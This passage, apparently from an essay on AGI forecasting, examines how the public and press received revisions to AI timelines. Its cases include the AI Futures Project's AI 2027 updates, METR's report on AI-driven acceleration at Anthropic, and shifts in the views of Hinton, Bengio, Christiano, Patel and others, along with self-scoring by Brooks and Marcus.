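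How far Kokotajlo moved his forecast therefore depends on which figures a reader compares. His most likely year for AGI moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028. His median moved by about two and a half years, from some time in 2028 to December 2030. News readers would have seen 2027 replaced by the early 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and could have concluded that he was off by seven years. Journalists correctly reported that his forecast had moved later, but they made the change look much bigger than it was.

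Their version spread quickly. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* told Romanian readers that the expert had changed his mind. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* asked whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) joked that AI wasn't developing fast enough and the end of the world would have to wait. It also reported that AI would be able to improve itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest", although the early 2030s was the median estimate.

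Some of these articles were more careful below the headline. tportal mentioned that 2027 had been the most likely estimate and not the only one, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines had been longer than 2027 all along. It also noted that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, although several of the headlines were about that.

The correction reached fewer people than the model it explained, at least on the AI Futures Project's newsletter. By early October 2026, the December post announcing the model had 188 likes there and the January clarification had 65, according to the project's list of posts.

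Most newspaper readers learned about Kokotajlo's revision from a headline about doomsday, and they had no way to tell a forecaster who had revised his median from a prophet whose date had failed. People in the experiments on scientists who admit mistakes read a short, accurate account of what the scientist had done. This difference may explain why Kokotajlo didn't get the credit for honesty that we might have expected from those experiments.

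It is harder to say how much this hurt him. He kept publishing, and he testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Being mocked in the press doesn't seem to have shut him out of policy discussions, though we can't know whether it lost him any invitations.

In July 2026 the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a plan for handling AI. Readers who remember the title *AI 2027* could easily mistake 2040 for a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

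### The dates come back

Three months after the January headlines, both men shortened their timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The table shows how the forecasts changed during 2026. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

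| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put them at roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. Kokotajlo (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The most important evidence came from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR had revised its measurements, and new models were continuing the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half.

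Kokotajlo also relaxed his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought that AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced this to one year. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new doubling rate this change alone makes the date a little over six months earlier. That is more than a third of the change in his median date for an Automated Coder. It came from his judgement about what the milestone requires, which nobody can check against METR's data. If a forecaster's hopes or reputation do influence a date, they are likely to do so through a setting like this. But Kokotajlo said openly that he had changed the setting, and explained why.

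He also said that some researchers at AI companies, whom the team respected, were standing by predictions even earlier than his. He gave their views only a little weight, noting that many other researchers had longer timelines.

The August update changed little. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, based on better modelling and evidence.

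Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI 2027 scenario's year might be right after all. They were responding to a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. They estimated that AI itself had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

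They tried several ways of turning this surprise into a date. Simple extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028. They also went back to their full model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, and the median date for a SAR in those was February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later, because progress in those futures was accelerating less sharply.

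This is a legitimate way to update, but if the evidence had less than a 4% chance under the model, the futures left after filtering are the ones built on the model's most extreme assumptions. A result that unlikely is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong in some other way. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that they had written the post quickly and that it might contain errors.

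All of them now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The post's title continues *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which is more definite than their forecast for TED-AI. In the original scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Those at the lower end of the range still think that even TED-AI will probably arrive after 2027. A year from now, a critic could make the same complaint about this title as about the first one.

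The November post got 318 likes soon after it appeared, more than any of the earlier updates, so the project's own readers noticed the shorter dates. The wider press may have covered them less than it covered the delay. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news story from November, quoted Lifland as fearing that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. But the story was about METR's report, and it presented Lifland as a worried expert without mentioning that he had changed his forecast. One example can't establish a pattern, although it is easy to see why editors would prefer a story about a delayed catastrophe to one about a forecaster's median moving back towards where it started.

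People who follow AI closely disagreed about whether the team had moved too far or too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought both complaints had some merit. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. But he also thought many of these updates should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration.

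Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that influential forecasts, including the original scenario and the team's recent updates, greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. He cited internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. If he is right, the team should have revised less in November, or not at all. Even the people best placed to judge the evidence disagree about whether the team revised too little or too much.

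### Does the series look like lock-in?

The title of AI 2027 can't explain why Kokotajlo's median first reached 2027. His median stayed there from December 2022 to January 2025, which at first sight is the most suspicious part of the record, but the team didn't start its first draft until January 2024, more than a year after he had settled on 2027, and didn't publish until April 2025. The scenario probably took its year from his median.

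His view also changed during the two years he kept the same date. If we read "2027" as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does, his median forecast went from about four and a half years away to two and a half. If we assume for simplicity that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, his estimate of that chance rose from about 14% to about 24%. GPT-4 and its successors came out during this period, so he had some reason to become more confident, but we can't tell from the date alone whether they justified the whole increase.

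Then he moved his median by almost three and a half years within twelve months, to December 2030. Even if his annual odds had stayed the same, a year without AGI would have moved it by one year. The rest was a change of view, which lowered his implied annual chance of AGI to about 13%, slightly below its level at the end of 2022. He made the first of these moves in February 2025, two months before he published a scenario set in 2027, and most of the others in the nine months after publication. If reputational lock-in were strong, those nine months should have been the hardest time for him to change his forecast.

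Kokotajlo also did not revise proportionally less than Lifland, even though he was the lead author, had always been closer to 2027, and so had more to lose by moving away from it. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median wait grew by about half, from 3.3 years to 4.9, while Lifland's grew by slightly less in proportion, from 6.3 years to 9. Both men belonged to the project, so this comparison lacks a forecaster with no stake in the title.

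A weaker form of lock-in is harder to rule out. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in four steps, to 2028, the end of 2029, 2030 and then December 2030. The record would look the same whether he had believed 2030 from the start and revealed it gradually, had learned of four disappointments one at a time, or was partly adjusting for the passing of time.

Lifland had earlier shortened his median five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be one in sixteen. The real chance should be lower, because time passing without AGI pushes a median later. He was probably revising too slowly. But he was gradually giving up a strong prior rather than defending a public position. Almost all of the revisions came before AI 2027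 was published, and he explained his starting point by saying that he had discounted the views of people who work on AI and AI safety because he assumed they lean towards short timelines.

The pace of the revisions does not suggest that the title made it easier to move back towards 2027 than to move away. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years during the year to January 2026. Over the next ten months it moved earlier by perhaps three years, though his exact figure is uncertain because the November post gives only a range for the whole team. If Mowshowitz is right that the team should have shortened its timelines months earlier, then in mid-2026 its members were holding on to dates later than 2027, whereas loyalty to the title would have led them to return to it sooner. There is also no evidence that the winter's headlines made them afraid of raising a false alarm a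 second time. Lifland and colleagues say that the METR report was the largest single reason for the change. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside, which is a good reason to trust its report more than a company's own announcements.

The November revision is weaker evidence about lock-in than the 2025 revisions because it returned the team to the year they are known for. A forecaster desperate to be proved right and one who simply followed the evidence could both have made it. The changes of milestone also make it harder to interpret. A SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it should arrive no later than a TED-AI, which has to outdo top experts at almost everything. By focusing on the SAR, the team could describe 2027 as likely while its members were still divided over TED-AI. But they also gave the TED-AI figures, so readers can hold them to either forecast.

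The next revision will be more informative if 2027 ends without a SAR. The team would then have to move away from the same year a second time, after announcing in a headline that it had been right "after all". The result might still be disputed, because the November forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, and the same post urges companies and governments to do so. If they do, the team could say, perhaps correctly, that the forecast was never properly tested.

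## How were other prominent revisions since 2023 received?

Most of the well-known people who changed their AGI forecasts between 2023 and 2026 kept their standing, and several gained influence. The camp they had moved towards usually welcomed them most warmly. Opponents mostly attacked the new forecast rather than the change, though some complained that the change had come too late.

The table lists the clearest changes, with the direction and rough size of each. The changes can't be ranked because each person forecast a different milestone.

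| Who | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 30 to 50 years, or longer | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI decades or even centuries away | A few years to a few decades |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 2023 | Too distant to worry about | Humans eclipsed "soon", with no firm date |
| François Chollet, 2025 | AGI in about ten years | About five years |
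| Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns on the job like a person | By 2030, AI as good as the best experts in every field |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for extremely powerful AI | About one in three within a year, if nothing slows development |

### Second thoughts in 2023

Hinton helped develop the training methods behind today's neural networks. In May 2023, at 75, he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do, because GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and because copies of a model could each learn something different and immediately share it with the others.

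He had no bet or book tied to his old forecast, and his career was nearly over. But he told the New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work.

Newspapers covered Hinton's change of view respectfully, usually calling him the godfather of AI. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly disagreed about the danger. The sharpest personal criticism came from Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, who had organised protests as a Google employee. She complained that Hinton hadn't offered support when people much earlier in their careers, such as Timnit Gebru, were risking those careers to criticise AI companies. Such criticism ought to encourage forecasters to revise early. But it could also lead someone who has already waited to keep putting off the announcement, because each further month makes it more awkward.

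Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, so his warnings evidently hadn't discredited him among other scientists. But the prize was for work from the 1980s, so it isn't evidence that his new forecast impressed anyone.

In August 2023, Bengio wrote on his blog that accepting his new conclusions was hard because it meant questioning his role, the value of his work and his own sense of worth. He thought people in that position are drawn to reassuring arguments. This account fits the research on self-image better than it fits a fear of what readers might think. But the two are hard to separate in a scientist whose readers are also his colleagues, and he was describing his resistance after he had overcome it.

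Yoshua Bengio probably had more to lose than Hinton, because he was still working and had founded Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. In June 2023 he argued that AI was an existential threat in a public debate in Toronto against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. His side narrowly lost, with audience support falling from 67% to 64%. Later that year the British government chose him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. The appointment would have been unlikely if governments had thought less of him for changing his mind.

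Hofstadter had tied more of his identity to the old view. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds arise from patterns that refer to themselves, and he had long doubted that computing power alone could produce real thought. In a 2023 podcast, he said it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, excitedly shared the interview. The New York Times columnist David Brooks, who had found Hofstadter's scepticism comforting, wrote a column about the change.

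Hofstadter's views had changed less than he made it sound on the podcast. His former student Melanie Mitchell had already written in a 2019 book that he told Google engineers in 2014 how much AI's progress terrified him. In the same month that the podcast spread, he published an essay in the Atlantic complaining that GPT-4's imitation of his writing was hollow. People who wanted a famous sceptic on their side had reason to ignore both the book's account and the essay.

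### The doubts of 2025

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people had turned bearish by October 2025. They found AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, too unreliable to use, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop even though it matched the existing trend.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, had contributed to the change of mood with a June 2025 essay arguing that AGI wasn't imminent. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and found that they couldn't learn from feedback over weeks as a new employee would. He called this missing ability continual learning and gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032.

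Readers took this as a retreat, but in December 2023 he had given AGI a 70% chance by 2040, which is compatible with a 50% chance by 2032. He was more cautious than some of his guests, but it isn't clear that he had become more cautious since then.

Patel's doubts don't seem to have hurt him much. Wiblin says Patel's interviews about missing abilities dominated the industry's story about itself that autumn. Executives also kept talking to him. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

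Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that October that AGI was about a decade away and that current agents produced "slop". Gary Marcus took the remark as evidence that AGI was not imminent. Elon Musk invited Karpathy to a coding contest against his company's next model, and Karpathy declined. Karpathy said he was a pessimist only by San Francisco standards and an optimist compared with people who deny that AI is progressing.

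Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. He is right about agents, but the words he quotes don't include a date for AGI, and someone can be astonished by a programming tool and still think AGI is ten years away.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought unusually fast progress. It also acknowledged a reasonable case for raising the chance of this happening by 2033, since the steady trend had become easier to trust. Such a mixed revision is hard to report as a shift toward either shorter or longer timelines.

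Chollet shortened his forecast, against the prevailing mood. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems, and had argued for years that language models alone wouldn't reach AGI. In the summer of 2025, he told Patel that his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from ten years to five because newer models could adapt to a problem while working on it. He could say that the systems had begun to acquire what he had said they lacked, so he didn't have to disown his earlier criticism, and neither camp had much to attack.

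Early in 2026, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, released a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened, just as they were shortening again. He now calls it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Joking about it probably did very little harm to his reputation, because he had been reporting other people's forecasts rather than publicly committing to one.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

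The largest recent wave of revisions followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training data and unreleased models' scores. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

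The main measurement came from an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depended heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have read the scores as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

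METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from researchers using AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

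In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

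Outsiders had to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR's researchers disagreed about some points, that METR takes no payment for such work, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. News of rapid progress could help a company in that position.

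### The revisions of November 2026

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the report convinced some experts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was closer than they had thought. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts back towards 2027.

Christiano, who helped invent the technique that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, changed his forecast even more. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 15% chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The first figure is equivalent to 2% to 3% a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that he now gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a single year if development doesn't slow down. The milestones differ and only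 the new figure is conditional, but the yearly chance has still risen more than tenfold.

He gave two reasons, both from the previous two months: AI had performed far better than he expected on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR and Anthropic had reported on the company's pace. He also volunteered that his most obvious error was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated", and that this had already been true a year earlier. He had promised to move to 40% by 2040 if an AI won olympiad gold. His new forecast goes well beyond that, so the medal can't explain most of the change.

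Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued in three public lectures, part of a series that Hinton hosts, that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make an AI takeover something like a coin flip. Rob Wiblin introduced the lectures by calling Christiano one of the most calibrated people he had ever met. Mowshowitz praised Christiano's speech and remarked that, apart from the timing, he might have described the same world in 2016. Neither treated Christiano's earlier, longer timeline as a reason to trust him less, and his caution made him more credible to people who were already worried.

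Coverage outside that circle was more skeptical. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the idea of AI overthrowing a government by May an outlier, and described a "small world" in which many premises remain hotly contested. As an example of how small that world is, it noted that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. Cotra had said that some of the evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

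Cotra's missed date did little harm to her reputation. Her 2020 report, Bio Anchors, compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that its AGI timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, but still calls the report "incredibly prescient" because it foresaw the AI boom and most of its assumptions beat those of its critics. Readers could credit her for the parts of the work they had been able to check, which they couldn't do for a forecaster who published only a year.

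Patel had also changed his forecast by November. The Long Game quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The METR report can't have started the change, because three weeks before it came out, HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quoted him as saying that systems matching humans in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away.

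Patel's earlier reason had been the lack of continual learning, and Wiblin could see no progress on it by July 2026, although agents had become useful without it. Patel may have decided that it mattered less than he had thought, or researchers may have made progress later in the year.

On 19 November, the military news site Defense One even used an expert's admission of error to attract readers, opening the headline of Croxton (2026) with *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The headline does not name the expert, and its effect depends on readers assuming that the expert used to be calmer.

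### "People are updating too quickly"

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, he withdrew much of that support in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He did this publicly while the views of people around him were moving the other way, so his case is useful evidence about how hard such a revision is.

His first objection is that METR's report measured only how fast AI is automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI research could be automated soon, but think AI would then need a great deal of data from other kinds of work to match experts in every field. METR collected no evidence on that second step. The objection weakens forecasts of superintelligence more than forecasts of an AI that is superhuman only at research.

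He also thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but researchers also use compute for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of experimental compute would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. However, a company whose researchers have become more productive would give them more compute, so AI's share of the credit depends partly on whether such indirect effects are counted. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it more useful, AI caused some of that acceleration as well.

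Tadepalli also tests the employees' estimates. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, well below the 12 times in the Slack polls, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best AI models. He doubts that the staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount or 30% of their computing power. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, and of only 1.10 to 1.12 times for the company's overall progress.

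The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while Anthropic's employees were comparing working with AI to working without it. The OpenAI researchers' gain over working without AI should therefore be more than 1.3 times.

Fourth, he argues that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models. If better internal AI were the main driver of progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that a gap probably remains between the companies' internal models.

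Finally, Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions posts by readers who felt physically ill at METR's results. The rule from the section on professional forecasters, that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's, shows when a lopsided reaction is a mistake. Suppose that before the report Ruth put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 20%, and thought METR equally likely to find fast or slow progress. METR finds fast progress and she jumps to 45%. For the two outcomes to average 20%, she would have had to drop to −5% if METR had found slow progress, which is impossible, so she can't go above 40%.

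The more predictable the result was, the less it should have changed her forecast. If she had been 80% sure that METR would find fast progress, she could have raised it to 25% at most. If Mowshowitz is right that the companies' own statements had made the result predictable, anyone who made a large revision in November had a forecast that was either too low before the report or too high after it. But the finding surprised some well-informed people, who could make large revisions without breaking the rule. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

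Other sceptics mostly treated the revisers as honest people who had looked at the wrong data. Naam, who trusts data on real work over benchmark scores, still called the forecasters smart and dedicated and some of their earlier predictions "stunningly accurate". Another sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones, said that METR's report "is missing too much". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warned against dismissing these forecasters as charlatans. Williams also separated their claims about where AI is heading from their claims about how fast it will get there, so sceptics can accept the direction without changing their own forecast dates.

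The least sympathetic response to the revisions was indifference. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has described the apocalyptic scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies advertise their products. People who never took the old forecast seriously have no reason to penalise anyone for changing it, but they don't give credit for the change either.

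### What went with a warmer reception?

A revision's reception seems to depend more on whether the forecaster is moving with the prevailing mood than on the revision's direction. Hinton shortened his timeline and won attention, Patel became more influential while arguing for delay, and journalists mocked Daniel Kokotajlo when he moved his AI 2027 dates later. Patel and Karpathy expressed doubts when many people were disappointed with AI, and Christiano raised his alarm when many were newly frightened. Tadepalli and Chollet moved against that mood without obvious harm, but neither had a large following that would feel abandoned.

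Famous sceptics who become worried get more attention than people who were worried all along. That helps to explain the interest in Hofstadter, who had never given a precise date. A record of accurate predictions can also help, as it did for Cotra. But fame also exposes people to attacks on their record. Critics of Hinton's warnings often recall that in 2016 he wanted medical schools to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them soon.

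The reasons given for a revision probably matter most to people who already follow the debate. Patel and Chollet each named an ability that AI lacked, so opponents could dispute whether AGI required it or whether AI had since acquired it. Hinton's comparison of brains with digital networks was harder to test, and most press coverage focused on who he was.

Unlike the other revisers, Kokotajlo had a year in the title of his best-known work. The others hadn't given the public such a memorable date, so journalists couldn't report that one had slipped. The title may not explain the difference in coverage, though, because this is only one case and he was also predicting that AI might kill everyone, which is more newsworthy than a missed date for continual learning.

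### Moving together

People changed their forecasts in clusters, in early 2023, the second half of 2025 and November 2026, possibly because they were all responding to the same events. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within four months of each other, shortly before Hinton and Bengio spoke up, and METR released its findings to everyone on the same day.

Anonymous surveys support this reading. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace et al., 2024) compared two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. As a group, the researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their public reputations did not depend on these answers, yet the group's forecast moved in the same direction as those of the famous revisers. Some researchers may have been following Hinton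 and Bengio, but they weren't doing it to look good.

The rival explanation is that changing your mind harms your reputation less when others change theirs too. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who copy one another to protect their reputations. In their model, able managers tend to see the same evidence, so a manager who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with everyone else.

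The fixed penalty from the section on professional forecasters shows how this could produce a wave. Suppose five forecasters have all announced 2035 but privately expect AGI 4.5, 3, 2.5, 2.1 and 1 years earlier. Each will change her announcement only if the square of that gap is larger than a penalty of 16. Only the first forecaster moves, because 4.5² is about 20. Now suppose the penalty is shared, so that the second forecaster to move faces half of 16, the third faces a third of it, and so on.

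| Forecaster | Gap in years | Gap squared | Penalty if she moves next | Does she move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 16 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | No |

Four of the five have now changed their public forecasts, although nobody learned anything new about AI after the first announcement. Those who followed will probably cite the latest report as their reason, even if they had privately believed the new date for a year.

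Mowshowitz comes close to describing this when he says that many of the November updates feel like "people fixing their failure to update previously". But that would be equally true of people who had not been paying attention. The mood also seems to change somewhat independently of the technology. Wiblin notes that even on the most pessimistic reading of the data, AI was advancing as fast as ever in late 2025, when people were most bearish. Their doubt therefore needs some explanation other than the measured trend.

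Following the crowd doesn't explain several of the revisions. Chollet shortened his timeline during a summer of pessimism about AI progress, and Patel revised his forecast before METR reported. Tadepalli withdrew an endorsement when agreeing would have been easier. The size of Christiano's change is also hard to explain as imitation, since his new forecast was more alarming than those of most people he could have copied.

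It can also be reasonable for a forecaster to give weight to someone with inside information. Patel told his interviewer about a person at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but said he couldn't explain why. But if twenty forecasters all give weight to what the same few people tell them, their forecasts will look like twenty independent judgements when there are really only a handful. Much of METR's evidence is secret, so people who revised because of its report were also partly relying on METR's judgement.

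Dated private forecasts would help distinguish the two readings. If evidence caused the November wave, anonymous forecasts should also have moved in November. If forecasters had been waiting for others to revise too, their private forecasts should have moved months before their public ones.

### Revisions that nobody sees

This section covers only people who changed their forecasts publicly, so it may understate the reputational risk of revising. Suppose 40 of 100 well-known forecasters privately change their minds. Ten expect their readers to take it well and announce the change. The other 30 expect trouble, so they say nothing or gradually stop mentioning a date. Even if all ten announcements go well, the 30 who stayed silent could still have been right about their own readers.

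Press coverage narrows the sample further, because journalists report a revision when the person is well known or the reversal is dramatic. A researcher who moves from 2041 to 2038 in a seminar goes unreported. Someone who reads the METR report carefully and keeps the same date has even less reason to publish anything, and could be keeping it because of lock-in, a strong prior or having expected the result. Mother Jones reported that some former sceptics had partly changed their views, but nobody has counted the sceptics who looked at the same evidence and didn't.

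## Do self-scoring and structured debate make revision easier?

Some forecasters who grade themselves in public have revised their forecasts, but nobody has shown that the grading caused the revisions. Structured debates about AI have barely changed participants' views. When psychologists invited colleagues to disown their own published findings, a few did, though many more had reason to.

### Marking your own work

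On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, space travel, and AI and robotics, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

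Brooks scores his own predictions, though he has never altered their original wording. Most of the dates in his AI table take the form "no earlier than" some year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it still counts as correct if the event happens thirty years later or never. Brooks is open about this. He now considers the dates he gave in 2018 for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them "not wrong" when they come due.

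He also decides what counts as a technology's arrival. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened but not in the way companies promised. For example, Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, many blocked junctions while waiting for staff to tell them what to do at dead traffic lights. The label is fair here, but he could also use it to avoid marking a failed prediction wrong.

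In mid-2026 Brooks used this discretion against himself. He had predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis that needed no human help before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counted Waymo's service even though it uses some human help, which made his prediction easier to refute. He then marked it correct 18 months early, because he didn't believe Waymo could grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027, and marked six other predictions early too. His reasoning about the taxis is plausible. But Brooks has no opponent who could object to his early scoring, as Scott Alexander had when he claimed his picture bet too soon.

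His 2018 table gives no date for AGI. The closest items are an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog (no earlier than 2048), and one that understands people as a six-year-old does (not before 2050). He left all of these unchanged in 2026. Only the early arrival of one of these systems could have refuted a prediction by now, so eight years of careful scoring have hardly tested them.

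In December 2025, Gary Marcus scored his own predictions for the year and counted sixteen of the seventeen "high confidence" ones as correct. Some of the outcomes he reported are easy to check, such as the absence of AGI. Others are matters of judgment, such as whether GPT-5 was "underwhelming", and a less critical judge might have decided them differently.

His first prediction for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. This extended his old view by a year without putting it at much risk. He also expected a lower score next time because the field had become more open to new ideas, which was candid but also gave him a flattering excuse in advance if his score did fall.

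### Ten out of ten

A perfect score on easy predictions is almost no evidence about a timeline. Suppose Ruth and Anton each assign probabilities to the same ten predictions for 2027. Both give a 95% chance to each of the first nine, such as that chatbots will still invent facts. The tenth is that AGI won't arrive in 2027. Ruth gives that 92%, in line with her table, and Anton gives it 99%.

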